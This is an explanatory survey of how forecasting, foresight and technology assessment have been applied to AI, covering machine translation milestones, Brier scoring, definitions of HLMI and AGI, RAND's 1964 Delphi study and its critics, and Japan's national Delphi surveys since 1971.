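# How technological forecasting and foresight have been applied to artificial intelligence

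## What forecasting, foresight and technology assessment try to do

Technological forecasting, foresight and technology assessment are three ways of studying where a technology is going, and they developed more or less separately. Military planners in the United States began to use forecasting seriously after the Second World War, technology assessment began there in the 1960s, and large foresight programmes spread through Europe in the 1990s. Since the 1960s people have applied all three to artificial intelligence (AI).

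A forecaster estimates when a technology will reach a stated performance, cost or level of use, or how likely it is to get there by a given date. Foresight is organised work on several possible futures, usually with many participants, to inform present decisions. ESPAS, the system through which the European Union's institutions study long-term trends together, describes it as "never about one future, but about different possible futures". Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually for a legislature or a government.

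### Machine translation as an example

Machine translation, the automatic translation of text or speech between human languages, has attracted all three kinds of study.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers about the future of AI. Forty-two of them estimated when a machine could translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no training as a translator, for most types of text and most popular languages. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible within eight years, by 2024.

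A foresight exercise on the same technology would suit a school that trains translators and must decide now how many students to admit. Its staff might describe one future in which machines draft and people correct, another in which clients accept raw machine output, and a third in which machines do well in English and Chinese but badly in small languages. They do not need to decide which is most likely. For each future, they ask what they would regret having done, and they look for plans that would work in all three. Schools do face such decisions. In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027, and many observers blamed AI.

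Two examples of technology assessment concern machine translation. In 2012, English was the only one of 31 European languages with good machine translation support. The European Parliament, which has two dozen official languages, has reason to care about speakers of the others. Its technology assessment panel, STOA, held a workshop on the subject in January 2017, for which Pataki and Tarlton (2017) prepared the booklet *Language equality in the digital age*. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, examines what machine translation means for language professionals and for society at large. It uses online job vacancies in ten countries to track demand for these professionals from 2015 to 2019.

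People use these labels more loosely in practice than the definitions suggest. Pataki and Tarlton, for example, worked in the Parliament's "Scientific Foresight Unit", which serves an assessment panel. The activities also depend on one another, because assessing a technology's consequences requires some view of what it will be able to do. This dependence creates an old difficulty called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, but by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change.

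### The families of method

Forecasting, foresight and technology assessment share several methods. Expert judgement means collecting experts' opinions, for instance in a Delphi survey, where anonymous experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Trend extrapolation means extending a measured curve into the future, such as the experience curve, which shows a product's cost falling as producers make more of it. Causal models use the assumed drivers of progress (money, chips, researchers) to estimate how much progress a given amount of them should produce. Scenarios are consistent accounts of one possible future, and in games people act out the decisions they would make in a scenario.

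### What makes a forecast checkable

The forecast "Machines will soon translate as well as people" cannot be checked. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to specify an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. People tend to leave out the rule, and the 2016 translation forecast is an example of the problems this causes.

The forecast included an event, a date and a probability. The best evidence on the outcome comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest in which annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the results. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and one human translation from English into German placed ninth of nineteen. The researchers'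 forecast used an untrained translator as the standard, so their date looks about right, or even a little late.

On a strict reading, the milestone could still be considered unmet. Three language pairs are not "most popular languages", and they don't include Czech or Arabic, which the question mentioned by name. The human translations at WMT also vary in quality. In 2023 the one from Chinese into English finished twelfth of sixteen, so a machine that beats the human entry has sometimes beaten a poor translation. Grace and colleagues also shortened the milestone in their abstract to AI outperforming humans at translating languages by 2024, which is a higher bar than matching an amateur.

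Even a careful rule for judging a forecast can stop working when the test it relies on changes. Suppose the survey's designers had written in 2016 that the forecast would be judged against the contest's human translation. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, deliberately made the test texts harder, so results from different years were no longer comparable. A year later, WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for its quality-scoring task would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected, which left that task without a purely human translation as a standard.

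### Scoring probabilities

Once a rule has settled the outcomes, a forecaster's probabilities can earn a score. The usual one comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing whatever statement would look good under the scoring rules over the one they believed. In its common modern form, his score for N forecasts is

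B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" both, so his figures are exactly double.)

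Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a machine will win next year's translation contest, a 30% chance that a large publisher will issue an unedited machine translation, and a 90% chance that the number of translators will fall. Only the first event happens. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is about 0.31, mostly because of the confident mistake about the number of translators. A forecast of 50% for each event would have scored better, at 0.25.

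Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected score by stating q.

Calibration is a related but separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because the forecaster could partly distinguish the wet occasions from the dry ones.

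All of this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. A single 50% forecast, like the one for translation, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it can't show much about the people who made it. Scenarios without probabilities have no Brier score, so they have to be judged by whether they improved anybody's plans.

### A capability, its use and its effects

Forecasts of AI often go wrong, or seem to contradict each other, because forecasters are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, separates three targets. The first is that a system with some capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is that people use it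 widely in products and daily work. The third is a measurable effect on society, such as on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the third. Somebody who expects human-level AI by 2030 and somebody who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Translation is further along than most uses of AI, and the three targets have clearly diverged there. Judging by the WMT evidence, the capability arrived around 2024 for some major languages. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' rice bowls?"; 樊, 2026) gives figures for wide use in China, taken from a talk in which the head of a Beijing translation school went through that year's national industry report. Some 99% of professional translators there now work with machines. Companies deliver almost 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine, and in about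 another 40% a person edits a machine's draft.

Despite those numbers, about 6.9 million people work in translation in China, and the workforce is growing by 0.9% a year. The industry's output shrank in 2025, though the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. The head of a translation school is hardly a neutral interpreter of these figures, but they do show that widespread use of AI translation doesn't necessarily mean the jobs are gone.

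Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate was released as an app, and found that employment of translators did worse where people used it more. In a later summary, *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) add that better machine translation has reduced the demand for foreign-language skills in general. Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a *Financial Times* column on the newspaper's Chinese site, FT中文网. Much of the period that Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied came well before machines could match a good human translator, so a free and mediocre tool was apparently enough to reduce the demand for new work.

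A forecast of one target is weak evidence about the other two, because the order of the three and the gaps between them are not fixed. Sarma and colleagues contrast the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months.

### Why AGI and HLMI are hard to define and to score

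The forecasts that get the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. The term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work counts or how much is "most". Other researchers have tried to measure AGI with tests adapted from human psychology. On one such scale, described by Sarma and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so forecasting it means predicting social effects rather than capabilities.

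Survey researchers prefer the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has changed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues started from that wording but made it stricter, so that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They noted that, other things being equal, earlier surveys with the easier definition should produce earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials.

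The versions of the HLMI question are easy to mix up. Sarma and colleagues attach the older, easier wording to dates given by respondents who had read the harder one. Anyone comparing two HLMI dates should first check that both groups of experts answered the same question.

Small changes in a question's wording can change a forecast greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, known as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their combined answers gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is very nearly the same event, and their 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the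 69-year gap but do not claim to know which is right.

It would be hard to settle in 2047 whether HLMI had arrived. There is no list of "every task", so one task that machines still did badly would be enough for a no. Machines have to be cheaper as well as better, so the judgement would also require prices. The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and people will disagree about how many jobs that covers. The hardest problem is that respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the narrower tasks in the same survey, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. On that reading, HLMI can arrive without anybody having built it, and someone would have to judge whether a laboratory could have done so.

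Forecasting websites need questions with a clear yes or no answer, so they replace AGI with a set of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates earlier, since narrow criteria are easier to meet than broad ones. The forecast can then be checked, but it is no longer about AGI itself. However well the question is worded, AGI will arrive at most once, so no expert can have a record of calibration on it. Trust in AGI forecasters therefore has to be based on how well they and their methods did on other questions.

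We still need to find out whether anyone in the past sixty years used these methods to anticipate advanced AI, and whether the methods worked.

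## The RAND Delphi study of 1964 and its forecasts of machine intelligence

In 1963 RAND, which did much of its work for the US Air Force, began asking experts when a long list of technologies would arrive, including several that would now count as artificial intelligence. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) covers a period ten to fifty years ahead, for which Gordon and Helmer found almost no tested forecasting methods. Governments were already planning that far ahead for weapons, cities and schools, and were relying on intuition to do it. Gordon and Helmer thought that if planners had to use expert intuition, they should at least collect it systematically.

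### Why RAND kept its experts apart

The usual way to collect expert opinion was to convene a committee. Gordon and Helmer wanted to avoid three problems with committee meetings: people yield to "specious persuasion", refuse to abandon views they have stated publicly, and drift towards the majority. Their colleague Dalkey (1969) added in *The Delphi Method* that the person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.

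RAND's alternative was the Delphi survey, in which respondents answered anonymously over several rounds and could change their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The organisers took a statistic of the final answers, normally the median (the middle answer), as the group's view, so respondents didn't have to reach a consensus.

Dalkey gives a simple argument for using the median. Suppose five equally qualified experts predict that an invention will arrive in 1970, 1975, 1980, 1990 and 2010, making the median 1980. If it arrives in 2030, the median is still closer than the two earliest guesses. If it arrives in 1985, no guess is closer than the median. Someone who can't tell which expert is best therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random. But the argument doesn't establish how far off the whole group might be.

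### How the 1964 study worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation running the survey. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor.

The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per questionnaire.

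In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. From the replies they compiled a list of 49 items, including "chemical control over heredity". In the second questionnaire, panel members divided their probability for each item among a series of periods, such as 1965 to 1968. Gordon and Helmer then calculated the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance.

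The median year given for heredity was 1993. A quarter of the panel gave a date before 1982, and a quarter gave one after 2033.

The third questionnaire summarized the panel's opinions so far and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain them. The fourth gave the majority view, "by 2000", and the reason some members had given for answering with a later date or "never". These members thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, and could not do so until someone learned to grow a foetus outside the womb.

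| Questionnaire | Wording of the item | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| Third | Chemical control over hereditary *defects* | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Fourth | Chemical control over *some* hereditary defects, whether or not society accepts it | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

The gap between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 20. The forecast also proved very accurate. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in infants with an inherited immune deficiency. The dissenters' reason was wrong, since the doctors altered the children's own cells after birth.

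### Agreement is not accuracy

The narrowing alone does not explain the good result, because people can come to agree more without learning anything about the invention. If ten people guess a date, see that the median is 1990, and each move halfway towards it, the range of their answers halves but the median stays at 1990.

In the heredity case, the panel changed, and the question also changed twice, each time to something easier to achieve or interpret. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped narrow the range, and they were even less sure why the median had shifted.

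One item put to the automation panel began as "computing machines becoming the most significant source of intelligence on earth", which nobody could score. Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The revised item is a good forecasting question even by today's standards, because it avoids any argument about whether the machine really understands.

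In the third questionnaire the median date was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth it was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. Some members had argued for a date within 20 years because they thought general pattern recognition would be solved by then.

In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal questions of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its score at 155. That version couldn't read diagrams, though later ones can, so 2023 is about the earliest defensible date for the forecast coming true. That date is within the panel's third-round range but well outside its fourth-round range. The panel's median also moved further from 2023 as the members came to agree.

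The panel's membership also changed considerably between rounds. Participants returned 10 replies in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Only 15% of them answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one.

Across all the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least. Respondents continued to disagree on some questions, such as when a human brain would be linked directly to a computer to extend its intelligence. The automation panel's median forecast for this was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600.

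### What the panels expected of machines

The table lists the study's main forecasts about AI and automation. Where it gives two years, the median lies between them.

| Event | Median date |
|---|---|
| Automated language translators (science panel) | 1971–1975 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar (automation panel) | 1974–1979 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the current workforce | 1974–1979 |
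| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level, for industrial and national planning | 1979 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 |
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 |

Bauman (2020) reviewed the study fairly favorably in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future*, a short retrospective for RAND. She wrote that many predictions came true, citing automated translators and robots that have eliminated some jobs. This assessment is generous because it credits the panels for predicting an event regardless of when it happened. Gordon and Helmer had asked for dates, and most of the dates for AI were much too early.

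Machines translated some text in the 1970s, and from 1977 Canada used a machine translation system for its weather bulletins, which are repetitive and have a small vocabulary. Reliable grammar in ordinary text came with neural networks in the mid-2010s, roughly 40 years after the date the automation panel had forecast. WMT results suggest that matching good human translators took almost another decade.

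The forecast about office work was badly wrong. A quarter of the workforce was supposed to be displaced by 1979, but American employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979. Automation has since removed many office jobs, including those of most typists and telephone operators, but gradually, while other jobs appeared.

Almost everyone on the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel rated ten possible remedies. New kinds of employment and retraining ranked near the top, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last. In their own comments, Gordon and Helmer suggested that earning a living might become a privilege. One respondent objected that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment, a view that was much closer to the truth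 over the next few decades than the panel's.

Household robots are late as well. The panel's wording included "household slaves", and sixty years later the most successful domestic robot is a vacuum cleaner. (Robots do inspect sewers.)

The remaining two forecasts are harder to judge. Computers were interpreting electrocardiograms in many hospitals by the 1980s, which arguably meets the forecast about medical symptoms. But programs that could suggest a diagnosis for any patient's complaint became common only with the language models of the 2020s. Some panel members had doubted the forecast date because many symptoms are hard to quantify and because bacteria and viruses keep adapting.

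In the 1980s, airlines began using software to set how many discount seats to sell, and many companies now automate prices and stock orders. National planning by machine never spread. Whether the forecast about management decisions came true depends on how much of a manager's job has to be automatic, which the question didn't specify.

Gordon and Helmer warned readers about the uncertainty. The gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from 1964 to the median date. An event with a median of 2000, 36 years away, would typically have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024. The panels also gave dates by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened, and these were typically 1.8 times as far off as the 50% dates. At that ratio, a panel with a median of 1990 for the IQ machine would have been 90% confident of having it by about 2011.

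### Unexpected breakthroughs and self-fulfilling forecasts

Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". It could only narrow the dates of developments people could already extrapolate from the present. They tried to get around this limit by asking which inventions the world needed, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention.

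The panels foresaw some of AI's abilities but not the method that would produce them. They listed translation, diagnosis and high test scores as separate achievements, and nothing on their lists resembles a single program that learns all three from an enormous amount of text. The closest item is the mass production of computers with "motivation by education". Without some idea of the method, the panels had little basis for estimating how much computing power or data these abilities would take.

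Gordon and Helmer also discussed reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the thing forecast. For example, if Americans heard that they were about to lose the race to the Moon, they might work harder and win it. One panel member worried that respondents would shade their answers to influence events, and that stating a probability was circular if the statement itself would change that probability.

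Gordon and Helmer accepted that people might shade their answers, but they had a neat reply to the charge of circularity. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after somebody announces that its probability is x. If announcements have no effect, f(x) is the same for every x. If they are self-fulfilling, f(x) rises with x, and if they are self-defeating, it falls. An honest forecaster needs a number x₀ for which

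f(x₀) = x₀

so that announcing x₀ makes x₀ correct. Suppose f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x, a self-defeating case. Announcing 80% brings the true probability down to 40%, and announcing 20% leaves it at 70%. Announcing 53% leaves it at 53%, so that is the consistent forecast.

As long as f has no sudden jumps, there is at least one such number. In the self-fulfilling case there can be several, and then a forecaster who is believed can choose which of them comes true. The argument also assumes that the forecaster knows f, which in practice nobody does. Gordon and Helmer rejected the idea that publishing their own results might change history. Three years later, the influence of forecasts on society was the main subject of Helmer's paper *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967).

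### Dalkey's experiments

By the late 1960s companies and public agencies were using Delphi widely, and Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished or under way. He wanted to know whether the method made groups more accurate. Since nobody could yet check forecasts for 1990, he asked students in Los Angeles questions whose answers he could check but they were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. They answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again.

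The group's median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When Dalkey had students answer twice without showing them the group's answers, their answers did not improve, so the feedback seems to have mattered. Passing on people's reasons, which Gordon and Helmer had considered essential to the method, gave no additional benefit.

Dalkey found that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than people who changed it, which partly explained why the group's average improved. Suppose the true answer is 100, the half of the group that holds firm averages 90, and the other half averages 40. The group's average is 65. If the second half then moves towards 65 and averages 55, the group's average rises to 72.5. This works only if the people who hold firm know more than the others, and on a question like the date of human-level AI, they may only be more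 stubborn.

He also compared Delphi with discussion in one experiment, in which small groups answered 20 questions by one method or the other. Delphi produced the better answer 13 times and discussion 7 times, a difference too small to rule out chance. An earlier study of business forecasts, which Dalkey cites, favoured Delphi more strongly, by 13 economic indicators to 2.

Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the test with forecasts instead of almanac questions. In May 1969 they asked 151 students about events up to six months away and later found answers to 32 of the questions. One was how many minutes the first American to leave the lunar lander would spend on the Moon's surface. The answer was 135, and the groups were off by a factor of about five on average. After feedback, group medians improved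 in 45 cases, got worse in 14 and did not change in 69.

The students' answers also converged much faster than they approached the truth, a pattern Dalkey and Brown called "overconvergence". On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread of the answers, typically by a factor of 1.8. Anyone who used the spread as a measure of uncertainty would have been more overconfident after the second round than after the first.

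In the first round, before anyone had seen the group's answers, questions with a narrow spread of answers tended to have smaller errors. Agreement is therefore some evidence of accuracy when people reach it independently, but much weaker evidence when they reach it by looking at each other's answers.

### Sackman's attack and the case for the defence

RAND also published the harshest criticism of its own method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and that companies and governments should stop using it until experiments showed that it worked. He thought it might still have some value as an informal exercise to get people thinking.

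Several of his criticisms apply to the 1964 study. He complained of vague questions, and Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps a majority of theirs were ambiguous. He also complained that organisers chose their experts unsystematically, and half of the RAND panel had come from RAND. He thought that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion" rather than real consensus. The overconvergence described by Dalkey and Brown supports at least his claim about suggestion.

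He also charged that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. If so, Dalkey's results with students probably do apply to expert panels, which helps the defence of Delphi, but there is also little reason to recruit experts.

The defenders' best argument is that planners were going to use expert intuition anyway, and Gordon and Helmer had already argued in 1964 that the same objections applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of using it. Sackman did not answer this argument because he chose not to compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. He recommended better questionnaires, designed by suitably trained social scientists. These would have fixed much of the vague wording, but the IQ question was already fairly precise, and the panel's forecast was still off by more than 30 years.

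*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, defends forecasting more broadly. It concedes that forecasts are frequently inaccurate but argues that they are valuable because they help planners tell "genuine and avoidable uncertainty" apart. By that standard, the 1964 study has a mixed record on AI. The early rounds showed real disagreement about machine intelligence, which was useful to know, but the later rounds removed much of that disagreement.

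Sackman's strongest point was that nobody had checked Delphi forecasts against independent results, though Dalkey had done so for almanac facts and for events a few months away, where the method brought a modest improvement. In 1974, no one could yet check forecasts of 20 or 50 years, which were the reason for the 1964 study. Its AI forecasts can now be checked, and they give little support to using Delphi for dates that far ahead.

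Few organisations took Sackman's advice. Japan had already adopted the Delphi method for its national technology surveys in 1971, and researchers were still using it to study advanced AI in the 2020s.

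## Japan's national surveys since 1971 and the rise, fall and return of AI in them

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and no other country has kept one going as long. Each time, experts consider hundreds of possible developments, called topics, over about the next 30 years. They rate each topic's importance and say when they expect it to happen. The first survey had 644 topics and covered the period to 2000. The twelfth, answered in 2024, had 836 and covers the period to 2055.

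### How the programme works

Japanese officials imported the survey method from the United States while Japan was still catching up with richer industrial nations. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, a study of the programme, writes that they wanted a shared view of priorities to guide national industry. In 1972, ministries used the results to signal to companies that they should back the fax machine. Most other countries lost interest in forecasting after the oil crisis of the 1970s because their forecasters had not predicted it. Japan continued its surveys because its planners thought that an unpredictable future made it important to keep their information up to date.

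NISTEP, a research institute now part of the science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth, published in 1992. Committees of experts, usually one for each field, write the topics. For the 2005 survey, about 170 experts met several times and chose 858 topics for their promise and the expectations attached to them, according to the Korean translation, KISTI's *2035년의 과학기술*. For the 2019 survey, 74 panel members worked from the previous topics, keyword trends and maps of current research, according to NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査について」 参考資料* (2019). They settled on 702 topics.

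The programme has become much broader than a Delphi survey. In 2001 NISTEP added committees of social scientists and other experts to consider what society would need. In 2005 it added a study of fast-growing research areas and scenarios written by prominent individuals. It also began asking separately when a technology would work and when people would be able to use it. The 2010 exercise focused on global and national problems, and the 2015 survey was the first to run online.

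The twelfth exercise had four parts: a search for early signs of change, workshops on the futures people want, the Delphi survey and scenarios. NISTEP counted 4,761 experts in the Delphi survey and about 260 participants, many of them young, in the workshops. By the definitions used so far, the programme is foresight that includes a large forecasting exercise.

### Counting the AI topics

NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the institute's database of about 10,000 topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent, 人工知能. Their paper, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* ("Changes in technology forecasts about generative AI and artificial intelligence"), reports 122 matches, all from the fourth survey onwards.

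| Survey | Published | Topics that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 1987 | 13 |
| 5th | 1992 | 14 |
| 6th | 1997 | 10 |
| 7th | 2001 | 5 |
| 8th | 2005 | 1 |
| 9th | 2010 | 0 |
| 10th | 2015 | 6 |
| 11th | 2019 | 29 |
| 12th | 2025 | 44 |

The surveys' different lengths hardly affect the pattern. AI appeared in 1.2% of topics in 1987, 0.1% in 2005 and 5.3% in 2025.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the first peak to the AI boom of the 1980s, when Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project, and the second rise to the boom that began around 2010. The survey committees choose their topics up to several years before publication, so the surveys lag behind the field.

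The 2010 survey looked ahead to 2040 but did not ask its experts when anything called AI would arrive. Only two years later, a neural network won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the current boom in AI followed. Some of the experts may have had excellent views on the subject, but a Delphi survey collects answers only to the questions on its list, and further rounds can't make up for a missing question.

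Committee members tend to know what is active in their fields, so if they start from the last survey and recent trends, few will argue for keeping an unfashionable subject. By 2005 the only remaining AI topic was a chip that understands emotions, whose importance experts had scored at 64 out of 100 in 1997, 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005. The focus on social problems in 2010 may also have pushed out topics about techniques.

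To widen its sources, NISTEP has polled experts every year since 2020 for developments that the next survey might include. In one of these polls, everything the experts named in agriculture and food fitted a sub-field from the 2019 survey, according to NISTEP. Three suggestions matched none of the 2019 topics, including a chemical that makes parasitic plants sprout when there is no host to feed on. The poll is useful for finding missing topics within known areas, but there is less evidence that it can find whole areas the survey has missed.

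### What a keyword count leaves out

Although its count was zero, the 2010 survey included a topic on automated driving on expressways, which we would now call AI. Many researchers at the time avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and described their work as machine learning, pattern recognition or robotics.

The 2015 figure is even more misleading. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) lists AI first among 12 computing sub-fields, followed by vision and language processing. These sub-fields had 114 topics in total, but the keyword search finds only six in the entire survey.

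The topics it misses include two that Cuhls describes. One is a social consensus on relations between people and robots, based on a new version of Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics". The other is technology that finds and fixes minor bugs in large programs, which the experts expected around 2024 or 2025. This was a good forecast, as programmers were using language models for that by 2025.

For recent surveys, the count is too high. The 2025 matches include sorting demolition waste and prioritizing emergency calls, where AI is one component among several, so some of the growth comes from people using the term more freely. The term has also gained prestige. The computing field was called "ICT and analytics" in 2015, but its name begins with "AI" in NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024).

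### How the topics changed

Kishimoto and Tomizawa see a clear difference between the AI topics of 1987 to 2005 and those of 2015 to 2025. In medicine, the earlier surveys included only one idea, a hybrid brain made by joining computer chips to living cells, and repeated it four times. The later surveys included devices that quickly identify diseased tissue, systems that guide treatment and software that proposes new drug compounds.

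The later topics are more practical, partly because early versions of many of them already existed when the committees met. The three topics on stopping disinformation, for example, date from 2019 and 2025, when disinformation was already a familiar problem. Some ideas appeared in both periods. The 1987 and 1992 surveys included a workstation that stands in for a secretary, and the 2025 survey included a personal AI that acts as doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary.

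The importance scores from the first period are more revealing than the topics. In 1987 the experts gave 90 to robots that work in space and 89 to a system for safe take-off and landing. They gave 61 to the secretary, 51 to a teaching machine with a veteran teacher's knowledge and 30 to an AI that advises families at home. In 1992 a conversational AI that offers hints for new ideas got 49. People now use chatbots for the four lower-scoring purposes.

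The experts rated importance, not likelihood, and a space robot may well have mattered more to a government in 1987. But NISTEP's surveys are meant to help officials set priorities, and officials who followed these scores would have ranked the chatbot's main uses near the bottom.

Work has also returned as a subject. RAND's 1964 panel expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in the 1970s. Japan's 2019 survey included a topic describing a society where AI is widespread and 30% of working-age people do not work. That topic scored 62. A more optimistic version in the 2025 survey, in which AI creates jobs and halves working hours, scored 86, as high as any AI topic in that survey.

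### Advanced AI in the 2025 survey

Two of the 2025 topics concern much more advanced systems. General-purpose AI that performs at least as well as experts scored 79 for importance, and AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment or proof scored 72. A topic on how to respond to a "singularity", when AI surpasses people, scored 78. The topic on handling enquiries at a service counter scored higher than all three, at 80.

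Differences of a point or two in the importance scores mean little, because respondents choose which sub-fields to answer, so different people rate different topics. Still, the experts apparently did not regard AI that does science as a national priority. Kishimoto and Tomizawa list these scores but not the expected dates, so their paper does not show whether the experts expected these systems soon.

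AI has advanced quickly since the experts answered in the summer of 2024. *AI for Science時代の科学技術・イノベーション戦略*, a lecture abstract published by the Japanese enzyme company Amano Enzyme, draws on a 2026 report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. It says AI has begun to generate hypotheses, search for good experimental conditions and connect knowledge from different fields. These abilities cover much of the survey's hypothesis topic within two years, although the survey looks about 30 years ahead.

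Like HLMI, the general-purpose topic is harder to judge, because AI now outperforms specialists at many separate tasks and someone has to decide how many are enough.

The final report on the twelfth exercise, published in March 2026, gives AI a large role in daily life. Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* ("Living together across boundaries"), describes a vision of 2050 in which people live alongside AI and robots as partners. One proposal is to leave some tasks only partly automated so that people stay curious and creative. Yet none of the five topics that experts rated most important was about AI. They were recycling materials in battery production, managing urban floods, detecting river levees that are about to fail, protecting control systems and connected devices from intruders, and forecasting weather disasters.

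### How many forecasts came true

NISTEP regularly asks experts to judge whether topics from past surveys have been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that around 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. She takes this as evidence that the results are somewhat reliable.

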